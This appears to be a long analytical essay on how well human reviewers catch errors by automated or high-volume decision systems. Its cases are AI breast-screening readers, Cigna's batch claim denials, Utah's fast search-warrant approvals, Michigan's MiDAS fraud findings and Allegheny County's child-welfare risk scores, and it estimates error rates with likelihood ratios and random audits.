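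The AI's threshold for flagging a case matters too. When Kelly and colleagues ran the AI at working clinics without letting it affect patients' care, it initially flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other. The first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set the thresholds with data from 2016, and by 2023 the images had changed so much that the thresholds no longer worked as intended. Had the AI been in real use, panels would have received many false alarms until somebody adjusted it.

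A German study kept both radiologists and added the AI as a third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the two radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and cases with the AI's highest risk score also went to the consensus meeting. ReachMD's *AI as a Third Reader in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) reports that the programme found cancer in 0.75% of women, compared with 0.68% for double reading alone. That is about seven more cancers per 10,000 women, but there were more cases to discuss and a smaller share of them were cancers.

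The benefit of an independent reader depends on whether the consensus panel acts on its flags. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes results from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with 54,991 women. The panel recalled 14.2% of women when a single radiologist had flagged the mammogram, but 4.6% when only the AI had. Yet 22% of the women recalled after an AI flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after one radiologist's flag.

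Part of that gap could arise because panels recalled only the most alarming of the AI's cases. But multiplying the two rates gives about 10 cancers found per 1,000 AI-only flags and 5 per 1,000 single-radiologist flags, even though panels followed up the AI's flags at a third of the rate. The panels seem to have given the AI's flags too little weight. Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, will show more clearly how many cancers the panels dismissed.

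Warren and colleagues already had more than three years of follow-up, so they could count such cancers. Their pairs overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls (74%), but also 93 correct ones. Of the roughly 330 cancers that the AI recalled and human readers had found at the original screening, the pairs overruled the AI on only 13, though they could see the first reader's opinion.

The other 80 women had cancers that surfaced later, between rounds or at the next screening. The published detection rates imply that the AI had recalled about 105 such women, so the pairs overruled about 76% of these correct recalls, about the same share as for false recalls. For the additional cancers that an AI reader could have caught, the pairs' decision to uphold a recall had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so it carried almost no information about whether a woman had cancer. Final sensitivity and specificity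 were about the same with the AI as with two human readers.

The pairs often had good reason to be unconvinced. Experts had recorded the tumour's location for 84 of the 93 overruled cancers, and in 36 of these the AI did not mark the right place. It was right to flag these women but gave the pairs nothing useful to look at. In 24 others it marked only the cancer, and the pair still decided against a recall.

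## Fast approvals with unknown error rates: insurance denials and search warrants

The Strasbourg researchers could mark each second reading right or wrong because they had biopsies and two years of follow-up. Few organisations have comparable evidence on the decisions their staff approve. The public usually learns only how many items somebody approved and how long it took. Reporters obtained such figures for doctors at the American health insurer Cigna, and legal scholars obtained them for judges in Utah. Approvals were very fast in both places, but the figures don't show how many were mistakes.

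### Fifty denials in ten seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna decides which diagnoses it accepts as reasons for particular tests and procedures. Software flags claims that don't match, and company doctors then sign the denials in batches, according to former employees whose accounts Consumer Action (2023) summarises. The proposed action is a denial, the doctor's signature is the approval, and an error is the denial of a claim that Cigna should have paid.

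A former Cigna doctor described denying claims as "click and submit", taking about ten seconds for 50 claims, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, according to an extract in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*.

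At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Even if the doctors had spent all that time on a few claims and none on the rest, they could have given a full minute to only 6,000, or 2%. The medical director's total also implies short reviews, and this doesn't depend on the 1.2-second average. A doctor who did nothing else for 160 working hours would have less than ten seconds for each of 60,000 claims.

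A doctor who signs 50 insurance denials with one click approves both the wrong and the justified ones, so the likelihood ratio of an approval within the batch is 1, meaning it carries no information about which denials are wrong. The share of wrong denials is therefore the same after approval as it was in the software's output.

That share could be low. If the lists are good, a doctor who opened every file might agree with nearly every denial. It could also be high, because clinics may have entered the wrong codes, or patients' files may contain good reasons for the tests that no code expresses. The speed of the approvals limits how much the doctors could have contributed, but it doesn't show how well the lists work.

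The approval rate is also unknown, because the 300,000 figure counts only the denials that doctors signed and leaves out any flagged claims they declined to deny. If doctors had removed the doubtful claims from each batch before signing, their signatures would carry some information, but the phrase "click and submit" suggests that they didn't.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It told ProPublica that it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also denied that PxDx lets its doctors reject claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to answer further questions. The first point concerns claims the system pays, which nobody had complained about. Cigna could support the second with a log of the patient files its doctors opened.

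### What the lawsuit has settled

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. The company called the suit baseless and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. By May 2025 the suit had six plaintiffs, according to the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025).

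The judge accepted Cigna's argument that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. They therefore couldn't establish that PxDx had handled their claims. If patients can't tell which process denied them, their complaints are a poor way to find the relevant decisions, let alone count the wrong ones.

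Another plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026. Two remained, along with what the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) calls a "putative class, if any". The case was still open on 24 August, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) asking for more time.

### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

A separate lawsuit, filed against UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, is the source of the 90% figure that people often quote for wrong denials by insurers' software and sometimes attribute to Cigna. It concerns a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care, for instance in a nursing home, after leaving hospital, whereas PxDx checks codes on bills that are typically a few hundred dollars. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the program's estimates to stop paying too early, that patients won about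 90% of their appeals, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. UnitedHealth says nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions.

Suppose the alleged rates are right, so that out of 100,000 denials, patients appeal 200 and win 180. Nobody rechecks the other 99,800, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were sound, to 99.98%, if none were.

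To narrow the range, we'd need to know how much more often people appeal a wrong denial than a sound one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an appealed denial is wrong are the odds for all denials multiplied by that ratio. A 90% success rate means odds of 9 to 1, so people must appeal wrong denials nine times as often as sound ones if half of all denials are wrong, and 171 times as often if 5% are. The success rate equals the error rate only if people are equally likely to appeal either kind, but people who think they have no case rarely appeal.

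A reversal is also imperfect evidence that the denial was wrong. An insurer may reverse a denial because the patient sent new documents, or because the bill is too small to be worth disputing. Patients may also decide that a small bill isn't worth disputing. According to Consumer Action, former employees said Cigna knew that many patients would pay a PxDx bill rather than contest it.

A rise in denials also doesn't show how many denials were wrong. The consultancy NFP reports that a US Senate committee linked claims software to a surge in denials of care after hospital stays, and that state legislatures are considering limits on insurers' use of AI. But more denials could mean more mistakes, or fewer payments for care that patients didn't need.

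Random re-review avoids the problem because patients don't choose which cases are reviewed. If independent doctors re-examined 300 randomly chosen PxDx denials and found 30 of them wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between 7% and 14%. At 20 minutes per file, this would take 100 hours, as long as Cigna's doctors spent signing the 300,000 denials. An agency can also re-examine every decision, as Michigan did with its computer-made fraud findings, but a few hundred random cases are enough for a useful estimate.

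At least one regulator has rechecked a random sample of insurers' denials and published the results, though not for PxDx. In a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services sampled denials from 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers, the private companies that run an alternative to the public health insurance for older Americans. The report found that 13% of the denied requests for advance authorisation met Medicare's coverage rules, and 18% of the denied payment requests met the coverage and billing rules.

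The same office had reported in 2018 that patients and providers appealed only about 1% of such insurers' denials and won about 75% of those appeals. The two reports cover different years and mixes of claims, but treating the success rate of appeals as the error rate would have given an estimate at least four times too high.

### Three minutes for a search warrant

Utah's judges approve search warrants without any AI, but their working conditions are much like those of many people who review automated systems. They work on a screen, at any hour, with more requests waiting. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a warrant to be based on probable cause, which roughly means a reasonable basis for believing that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. A police officer enters the facts of the case in an electronic form, and the judge on call gets a message, opens the form and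 approves or refuses the warrant. An error here means approving a search that lacks probable cause or goes further than the facts justify.

Since March 2017 the system has recorded, to the second, when the judge opens an application and when the judge decides it. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 applications submitted up to January 2020. The median review took 3 minutes 3 seconds, and judges finished about one in ten within a minute. Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved just over 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually. With withdrawals included, the figures are 89.9% and 97.0%.

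The 93% figure is a better guide than the 98% to how often judges object. About a tenth of applications were at first refused or withdrawn, and seven in ten of those were later resubmitted and approved. If the officer fixed a real defect before resubmitting, the judge who sent the application back had caught an error.

Judges refused about 6.5% of first applications that officers didn't withdraw. If 5% of these applications lacked probable cause, the judges could have caught all the bad ones, but if 20% did, the judges caught at most a third.

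Some evidence suggests that judges don't approve warrant applications blindly. They took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds to refuse an application and 2 minutes 50 seconds to approve one, although some of the extra time may be spent stating a reason. Judges with law degrees and former prosecutors approved less often than others. This is only a correlation, but judges who never read the applications would have no reason to differ by training.

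Within the same district, some judges approved nearly every warrant application while others approved less than 80%. If two such judges received equally good applications, they would disagree on at least about 20% of them. One judge must be wrong in each disagreement, so their error rates would add up to at least about 20%, though the gap doesn't show which judge is making the mistakes. The legal scholar Máximo Langer, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, finds its concerns persuasive, including the suspicion that judges who approve everything aren't reviewing applications as they should.

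Warrant reviews were already fast before electronic filing. In a 1985 study cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues, observers timed 84 warrant proceedings in person and found a median length of 2 minutes 12 seconds. No rule sets a minimum review time. Julie Jonas, a law professor, said in CBS News' *How does a search warrant get approved?* that the approval rate didn't surprise her, because judges tend to assume the police have done their job.

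### Could the judges have read them?

The median approved application has 979 words. An average adult, who reads nonfiction at about 238 words per minute, would need about four minutes to read it. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or didn't finish at least half of the applications they approved.

Easy cases don't appear to explain the speed, because the median approval time changes little when they are excluded. Drunk-driving warrants, which ask for a blood sample, are nearly identical to one another and urgent because the body breaks down the alcohol. Without them, the median rises only from 2:50 to 3:11. Excluding applications that closely resemble another one lowers it to 2:38, and counting only first submissions gives 2:53.

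A better defence is that judges skip the standard wording and the officer's list of qualifications. In the study, a language model isolated the facts of each case, which came to a median of 465 words. An average adult can read that in just under two minutes. A judge who went straight to the facts of a typical application could read all of them and have almost a minute left to decide, which is little time for thought but far more than 1.2 seconds.

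The researchers also found almost no correlation between an application's length and the time spent on it (0.069, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo says this suggests "a perfunctory reading". The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Some recorded approval times run to 43 hours, presumably because a judge left the file open, and a few such values can hide a real relationship. The medians for different crimes, which extreme values hardly affect, do show one:

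| Suspected crime | Median length in words | Median time to approve | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| Vice or morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

The last column divides length by review time. Vice applications are about twice as long as motor vehicle applications, and judges took about twice as long to review them. The motor vehicle reviews may be shorter partly because the facts are simpler. But after adjusting for the type of warrant, the judge and other factors, de Figueiredo and colleagues find that each additional 600 words goes with an extra minute of review. Judges seem to spend longer on longer applications, but they get through the extra text at about the speed at which people scan for keywords.

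The fastest approvals are harder to defend. One judge approved a no-knock search at night 46 seconds after opening an application with almost 2,700 words of dense facts. The judge would have had to read about 3,500 words per minute to finish it. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for "a rose gold iPhone" that named neither an owner nor a place, so its wording allowed police to seize any such phone.

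### Twelve minutes or three

In April 2026 the Utah judiciary disputed the study in a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). The judiciary said that it had raised concerns about the method and pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that the authors had chosen not to correct them. By the judiciary's own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

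An average of 12 minutes is compatible with a median of three. In the researchers' data, the average is 22 minutes 45 seconds, partly because the longest recorded review lasted 126 days. Removing the 17 longest of the 33,465 reviews cuts the average to 9 minutes 3 seconds but does not change the median. For an earlier set of nearly 9,400 approvals, The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported an average of about eight minutes, although judges had approved almost 60% of them in less than three.

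Measured review times also depend on when the clock starts. Techdirt's *Disrupting The Fourth Amendment* gives figures for the year from April 2016, before the system recorded when a judge opened a file, so the times apparently run from the officer's submission. Two dozen of more than 8,400 warrants, or about 0.3%, took less than a minute. In data timed from when the judge opened the file, about 10% did. Review time is a fair measure of reviewers only if it excludes the time a request spends waiting.

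The charge of inaccurate data is more serious, but the quoted statement doesn't specify the errors. De Figueiredo and colleagues discuss one possible error. Some judges said the software had logged them out in the middle of a review, and if the clock restarted when they logged back in, the recorded times are too short. The researchers found no sign of this but concede that a restart probably wouldn't show in the data they received. Other recorded times are too long, because the clock keeps running when a judge is interrupted. The judiciary could settle much of the dispute by publishing its own median review time and the share of reviews under a minute.

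The courts made a stronger objection in 2019, during an earlier argument over warrants. They said no evidence showed that judges were violating anyone's rights (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2019). Review times can't show either that judges violated rights or that their approvals were right.

### Rereading the approved warrants

De Figueiredo and colleagues looked for mistakes by reading 231 randomly chosen approved applications and another 40 that judges had approved within a minute. They found several with little or no basis for probable cause. In one, officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat and asked for DNA samples from two suspects without explaining what the DNA would show. In another, the evidence pointed to one internet subscriber, but the officer asked to search everyone living in the house.

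This random sample could have given the remaining error rate, but the article reports only "several" bad warrants, without a count. Seven out of 231, for example, would have put the rate at 3%, with a plausible range from about 1% to 6%. The sample also can't show how much the judges' review contributed, because Utah's courts don't keep the text of refused applications to compare with the approved ones.

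Even a careful judge who sees only the officer's account can't detect a consistent lie. Police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot Breonna Taylor dead in her home in 2020, and later investigations found that officers had lied in the warrant application, as de Figueiredo and colleagues recount. But a careful judge could have noticed that the application also contained little or no evidence for entering without knocking. The judge reportedly signed five such warrants in twelve minutes.

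Court challenges to warrants are as selective as insurance appeals. The person whose home the police want to search isn't there to argue when the judge decides. Afterwards, someone the police search but never charge has no trial in which to contest the evidence. Lawsuits for damages are rare, and courts can admit evidence from an invalid warrant if the police relied on it in good faith. The number of successful challenges is therefore a poor measure of how many warrants judges should have refused.

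### Weak applications that officers never file

One innocent explanation for the high approval rate is that officers file only strong applications because they know a judge will review them. De Figueiredo and colleagues accept that this may explain much of their result. Officers gain nothing from a request that a judge refuses, and they deal with the same judges repeatedly, so a reputation for poor applications would hurt them.

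If officers drop weak applications because they expect a judge to review them, the likelihood ratio understates the value of review. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 searches officers want to make lack probable cause. Officers drop 17 of those because a judge will review them, which leaves 83 applications, 3 of them bad. The judge refuses one bad application and no sound ones, so the approval rate is 99% and the likelihood ratio is 0.67. The judge's reading lowers the error rate only from 3.6% to 2.4%, but the review requirement as a whole lowers it from 20% to 2.4%.

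This deterrent effect depends on officers expecting judges to read their applications. If judges secretly stopped reading them, the approval rate would rise only from 99% to 100%. Once officers found out, the error rate would climb back towards 20% while the approval rate stayed at 100%.

The share of weak warrant applications a judge must catch to deter officers from filing them depends on how much an officer loses from a refusal compared with what they gain from a search. Suppose the officer gains *G* from a search and loses *L* from a refusal. Filing a weak application is worthwhile if (1 − *d*)*G* is greater than *dL*, which is true whenever the detection rate *d* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss equals the gain, catching half of the weak applications is enough. If the loss is only a tenth of the gain, the judge has to catch 91%. Utah's officers can revise a refused application and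 usually succeed, so they may lose little from a refusal beyond the time spent rewriting and some of the judge's trust.

Several officers also told the researchers that they often held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. This supports the idea that officers think about the judge before they file. It also means a strict judge may only delay a weak application until a lenient colleague can approve it.

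Cigna's software can't be deterred in this way, because it flags the same claims whether or not a doctor will open the file. The people who maintain the lists could improve them if doctors objected, but a doctor who signs 50 denials with a click raises no objections.

### How to test the innocent explanation

Utah would first have to keep refused applications. The state's public safety department told the researchers that it deletes electronic warrant records 21 days after submission. Independent lawyers could then read a random mix of approved and refused applications without knowing the outcomes. Their judgments would give the error rate, the detection rate and the false objection rate. A low error rate among the applications as filed would support the innocent explanation, and a high one would refute it.

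That still wouldn't show that the judges are the reason for the low rate, since officers might write sound applications anyway. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest random audits in which other judges re-examine a colleague's decisions. Courts could turn these audits into an experiment by announcing them in advance for some randomly chosen weeks and not for others, which could show whether officers file better applications when they expect closer reading. De Figueiredo and colleagues are more sceptical of a mandatory minimum review time, because it would delay officers without ensuring that judges read the applications.

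The results of the searches would also help. Officers file a return listing what they seized, and the authors are using these returns for further research, but their article doesn't report how often searches found anything. If searches approved within a minute turned up evidence as often as similar searches approved after ten, fast review would look less worrying. Search results are only a rough measure of error, though, because a justified search can find nothing and an unjustified one can still find evidence.

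Drunk-driving warrants would be the easiest place to start measuring error rates. Researchers have about 6,250 approved warrants, which judges reviewed in a median of 1 minute 58 seconds, and a blood test measures the driver's alcohol level regardless of what the officer wrote or how long the judge spent reading it.

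## Michigan's unemployment fraud findings, with and without staff

In 2016 and 2017, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency re-examined more than 60,000 findings of benefit fraud that nobody had appealed. A computer system called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) had started every case and decided most of them alone, while staff had taken part in the rest. The re-review therefore gives separate error rates for findings made with and without staff involvement. Neither Cigna nor Utah's courts have published a comparable rate for decisions involving people.

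In this case the proposed action is an accusation of fraud, and the approval is a staff member's decision to uphold it. An error is a finding of fraud that the evidence didn't support.

### From a discrepancy to a fraud finding

MiDAS went live in October 2013. It compared claimants' records with the wages their employers had reported, and it searched six years back, according to Michigan Public (2017). Five claimants later sued over the system, and in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked.

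When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic mail had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, the system recorded that they had deliberately misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that the mistake was unintentional. One question asked whether the person had applied for benefits because they needed the money, according to a lawyer's account of a state audit in InsuranceNewsNet's *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency*. Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS was not programmed to determine it.

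Some people say they never saw the questionnaire. The agency posted it to online accounts that they had stopped checking when their benefits ended, or mailed it to addresses they had left.

A person found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of twice that amount, or four times if the benefits totaled $500 or more. The agency told Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, to repay $7,095 and charged her a penalty of $28,380. If people didn't pay, MiDAS triggered the seizure of their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

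### 85%, 44% and the better-known 93%

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Two years later it published the results of its re-review in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Who handled the case | Findings re-reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

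In total, the agency overturned 43,928 of the 62,784 findings, or 70%, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

These figures leave out 4,955 cases that had been through appeals. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016) reports that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them, but people choose which findings to appeal, so that rate may not hold for the rest. The re-review covered more than nine in ten findings, which would otherwise have gone unchecked.

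The much better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, which the agency finished in late 2016. By then it had re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) specified that the computer alone had decided these cases, but later accounts often omit that detail. For example, Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* gives 93% as the error rate of the whole system.

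If those 22,427 cases are among the final 40,195, the agency must have reversed about 74% of the other computer-only findings, compared with 93% of the first group. That difference is far too large to be chance. Either the first cases weren't typical or the agency changed how it judged or classified cases. Re-reviewing more than 20,000 cases therefore gave a worse estimate of the overall reversal rate than a few hundred randomly chosen ones would have.

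### Did staff halve the error rate?

Nobody assigned cases to staff at random, so the difference between 85% and 44% doesn't establish that human involvement cut the error rate roughly in half. According to *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. Claimants who could be reached may also have answered the questionnaire, so these accusations may have rested on better evidence before an investigator looked at them.

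The agency also re-reviewed only the accusations that had ended in a finding of fraud, and it hasn't published how many accusations staff threw out. We therefore know the remaining error rate but can't calculate the staff's detection rate, their false objection rate or the likelihood ratio of their approval.

How much information staff approval carried depends on what share of the accusations were wrong when they reached staff. If it was 44%, the likelihood ratio is 1 and approval carried no information. If it was 85%, as among the computer-only findings, staff reduced the odds of an error from 5.7 to 0.79, a likelihood ratio of 0.14. That would be better than for any group of human reviewers in the earlier sections. To achieve it, staff would have had to catch 86% of the wrong accusations, throwing out at least 62,000, almost three for every one they upheld. An agency under attack for false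 accusations would have had good reason to mention that.

The boundary between the two groups is also unclear. In May 2017 the agency counted roughly 28,000 cases with "some level of staff involvement", but the final count of cases referred to an investigator was 22,589. The agency didn't explain the difference in its announcements.

Court records show how limited staff involvement could be. An employee opened the fraud cases against Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, but the decisions that followed are marked "batch", which means they were automatic. MiDAS completed them within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness still testified that an examiner had made the findings. If the group with a 44% error rate includes cases like this, the rate for findings that a person actually decided could be lower or higher.

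### A mistake in the rule itself

The best evidence on why human involvement left so many errors is a breakdown the agency published partway through its review, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By then it had re-reviewed 14,454 findings that had involved staff and reversed 6,872 of them (47.5%). The case counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

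| Reason for the reversal | Share of reversals | Approximate cases |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | 4,950 |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% | 1,030 |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% | 515 |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% | 345 |
| The hearing system had sent the case back | 0.5% | 35 |

Employers reported wages by quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. To compare the two, the agency divided each quarter's wages evenly across its 13 weeks, a practice called income spreading. Suppose someone earns $1,000 a week for five weeks, loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. Spreading the $5,000 over 13 weeks gives about $385 a week, so this person appears to have hidden that amount in wages in each of the eight weeks.

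The agency notified Khadija Cole, also a plaintiff, that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks, a pattern she attributes to income spreading. It demanded that she repay $362 for each week, a total of $4,706, plus a penalty of $18,824.

An investigator who rechecked such a case could divide the same quarterly total by the same number of weeks and get the same answer, since the arithmetic was correct but the rule behind it was wrong. More time or a warning about automation bias wouldn't have helped, because the quarterly total is the same whether or not the person worked during the weeks in question. The investigator needed weekly pay records from the employer to tell the difference, and a rule against accusing anyone without them.

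Agency staff who decided fraud cases used the same "logic trees" as MiDAS, fixed sequences of questions that led to a finding. If a claimant hadn't returned the agency's questionnaire, the logic tree required a finding of fraud, whether staff or MiDAS applied it. In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appear beside every step but one. The agency had sent the questionnaire to an address where she says she no longer lived. After she gave the agency a new address, it issued another fraud finding without resending the questionnaire. She won a late appeal in 2017.

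The consulting firm CSG Government Solutions had recommended income spreading for cases in which the employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. It had also recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions and that an examiner review each one, but the agency let the system decide alone.

CSG's version would probably have caught few of the averaging errors, since examiners would have looked at the same averaged wages. It would also have made objecting harder than agreeing, because examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the system. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. In signal detection terms, the approval requirement and the culture change would both have raised the criterion for objecting without improving anyone's ability to spot a false accusation.

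Even excluding reversals caused by averaging, the agency overturned about 20% of the remaining findings with staff involvement. An ordinary investigator could have avoided some of those errors. Reaching the claimant by phone might have prevented many of the 15% that were overturned because of new information, and waiting longer for replies might have prevented some of the 7.5%.

Staff did notice the problem when they looked beyond single cases. The director turned off automatic fraud decisions because employees told her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the court's later opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. Stephen Geskey, who headed the policy unit, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that the advice "went unheeded". An accusation that follows the rules looks normal alone, but thousands of them can look wrong to someone who knows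 roughly how common fraud is. Looking beyond single cases doesn't always reveal a problem, though. Geskey and a colleague investigated a complaint that the agency tended to treat every overpayment as fraud, and the colleague testified that they found no such tendency.

### What the reversals measure

The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't due but hadn't intended to commit fraud. MiDAS would have had a much lower error rate if it had been judged only on whether people were overpaid. But intent mattered a great deal to the people accused. Without a finding of intent, Cole would have owed at most $4,706 and no penalty.

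Some reversed findings may have been correct. The agency reversed averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often didn't, so a person who had worked while claiming benefits could be cleared for lack of evidence. The 44% is therefore the share of unsupported findings, which may differ from the share of innocent people.

The findings that were upheld aren't certain either. The agency was judging its own work, and reviewers who know that a colleague has already found fraud may be inclined to agree. Mendyk admitted fraud in a 2017 bankruptcy settlement but maintained in her lawsuit that she had reported the wrong wages by mistake.

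Even so, a full re-review is about the best ground truth available for decisions like these, because it doesn't depend on who complains. A random sample would have been enough to measure the error rates, but it couldn't have identified everyone owed money. The full re-review led to refunds of more than $20.8 million, and in January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to Carr. Some of the people MiDAS wrongly accused had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

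### After the law required a person

Since August 2015, trained staff have made all of the agency's fraud findings. The legislature wrote a similar requirement into law (MichiganVotes, *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522*). The Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency's *Unemp. Benefit Reduction; Penalties* (2016), written shortly before the bill passed, lists its main provisions. The agency may not find fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy, and must examine the facts and determine intent independently. It must have weekly wage information from the employer before finding fraud over unreported earnings, and may not use averaged quarterly wages to reduce benefits.

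The last two provisions probably matter more than the requirement for a person. They remove the cause of 72% of the reversals in the May 2017 breakdown, all of which came from cases where staff were already involved.

Fraud penalties then almost disappeared for a while. In 2018 the agency opened 4,506 cases for investigation and imposed $36,756 in penalties statewide, not much more than MiDAS had charged Cahoo alone. By late 2023 the year's total had reached $12.5 million from 30,938 cases, according to the agency's reply to auditors, *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023). The agency attributes the increase largely to more checks against other government databases and better responses from employers. Neither total shows how many findings were right.

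Later audits mostly found errors that instead favoured claimants. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that state auditors found missing or wrong penalties in 84% of a sample of 25 misrepresentation cases. The agency replied that MiDAS had not been programmed to impose the required penalties on claims under the federal pandemic programmes. So a process that included people had again let a software fault through.

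The agency also missed a lot of real fraud. A contractor estimated that between March and October 2020 the agency paid $2.7 to $2.8 billion on claims that probably involved impostors. Yet in the main pandemic programme for people who didn't qualify for ordinary benefits, it identified only 28 claims as intentional misrepresentation, according to McClallen's report on a state audit. The requirement for human approval probably didn't cause this, because the agency had moved its entire investigations division to other work in March 2020 and a programming error let payments go out before the fraud checks ran. Staff who review accusations can stop false ones, but they don't see fraud that was never flagged.

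The sample of 25 concerned penalties, so it doesn't show how often staff now find fraud where there was none. Re-examining 400 randomly chosen fraud findings made since August 2015, with weekly wages and the claimant's account in the file, would show whether fewer than 44% were wrong.

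## Caseworkers and risk scores in Pennsylvania and Poland

Michigan's investigators often had only the same averaged wages as the computer, so their checks could repeat its mistake. Staff on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, saw a computed risk score for each family, but they also had the caller's account and could open the family's records. After the county introduced the scores in 2016, a software fault made many of them wrong. Researchers later checked whether staff had followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones.

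Poland's job centres also let staff change a computed result. From 2014 to 2019, a program sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks changed fewer than 1% of the profiles, and nobody knows how many were wrong.

### A fault at the hotline

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, hotline staff decide whether to "screen in" the call, which means sending it for investigation. To help them, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses public records to estimate the risk that a child will be placed outside the home and the risk that someone will call about the child again. It converts each risk to a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool also displays a "mandatory screen-in" flag, but staff can still screen the call out with a supervisor's approval.

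The fault was in the live database queries, which wrongly returned zero for some inputs, so the score could leave out a family's earlier contact with the authorities. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores staff saw with recalculated, correct ones. It excludes calls that the law requires the county to investigate, since staff have no choice about those.

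The same researchers published a second analysis under the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), which shows how common the fault was. Of 10,946 calls between August 2016 and December 2017, 53% had a displayed score that was too low and 24% had one that was too high, though usually not by much. The effect on the flags was larger:

| | Flag displayed | Flag not displayed |
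|---|---|---|
| Flag due | 891 | 1,958 |
| Flag not due | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two thirds of the flags that should have appeared never did.

### Did staff follow the wrong scores?

Screening in a flagged call amounts to approving the tool's recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that staff screened in 66% of flagged calls overall and 57% of those with a wrong flag. The likelihood ratio of following a flag is therefore about 0.86, so staff were only slightly less likely to follow a wrong flag than a right one. Even that difference may be due to chance, because with only 41 wrong flags, the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 71%.

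Scores that were too low provide better evidence because there were thousands of them. Among calls shown with a score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose proper score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. Screening a call out is only loosely comparable to approving its score, since a score of 13 carries no recommendation. If it counts as approval, staff approved about 40% of the scores that were too low and 70% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 0.57.

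The extra investigations also seem to have been justified. When staff screened in a call whose score of 11 to 15 was too low, investigators opened a case for the family more than half the time, compared with 15% for the other calls in that range.

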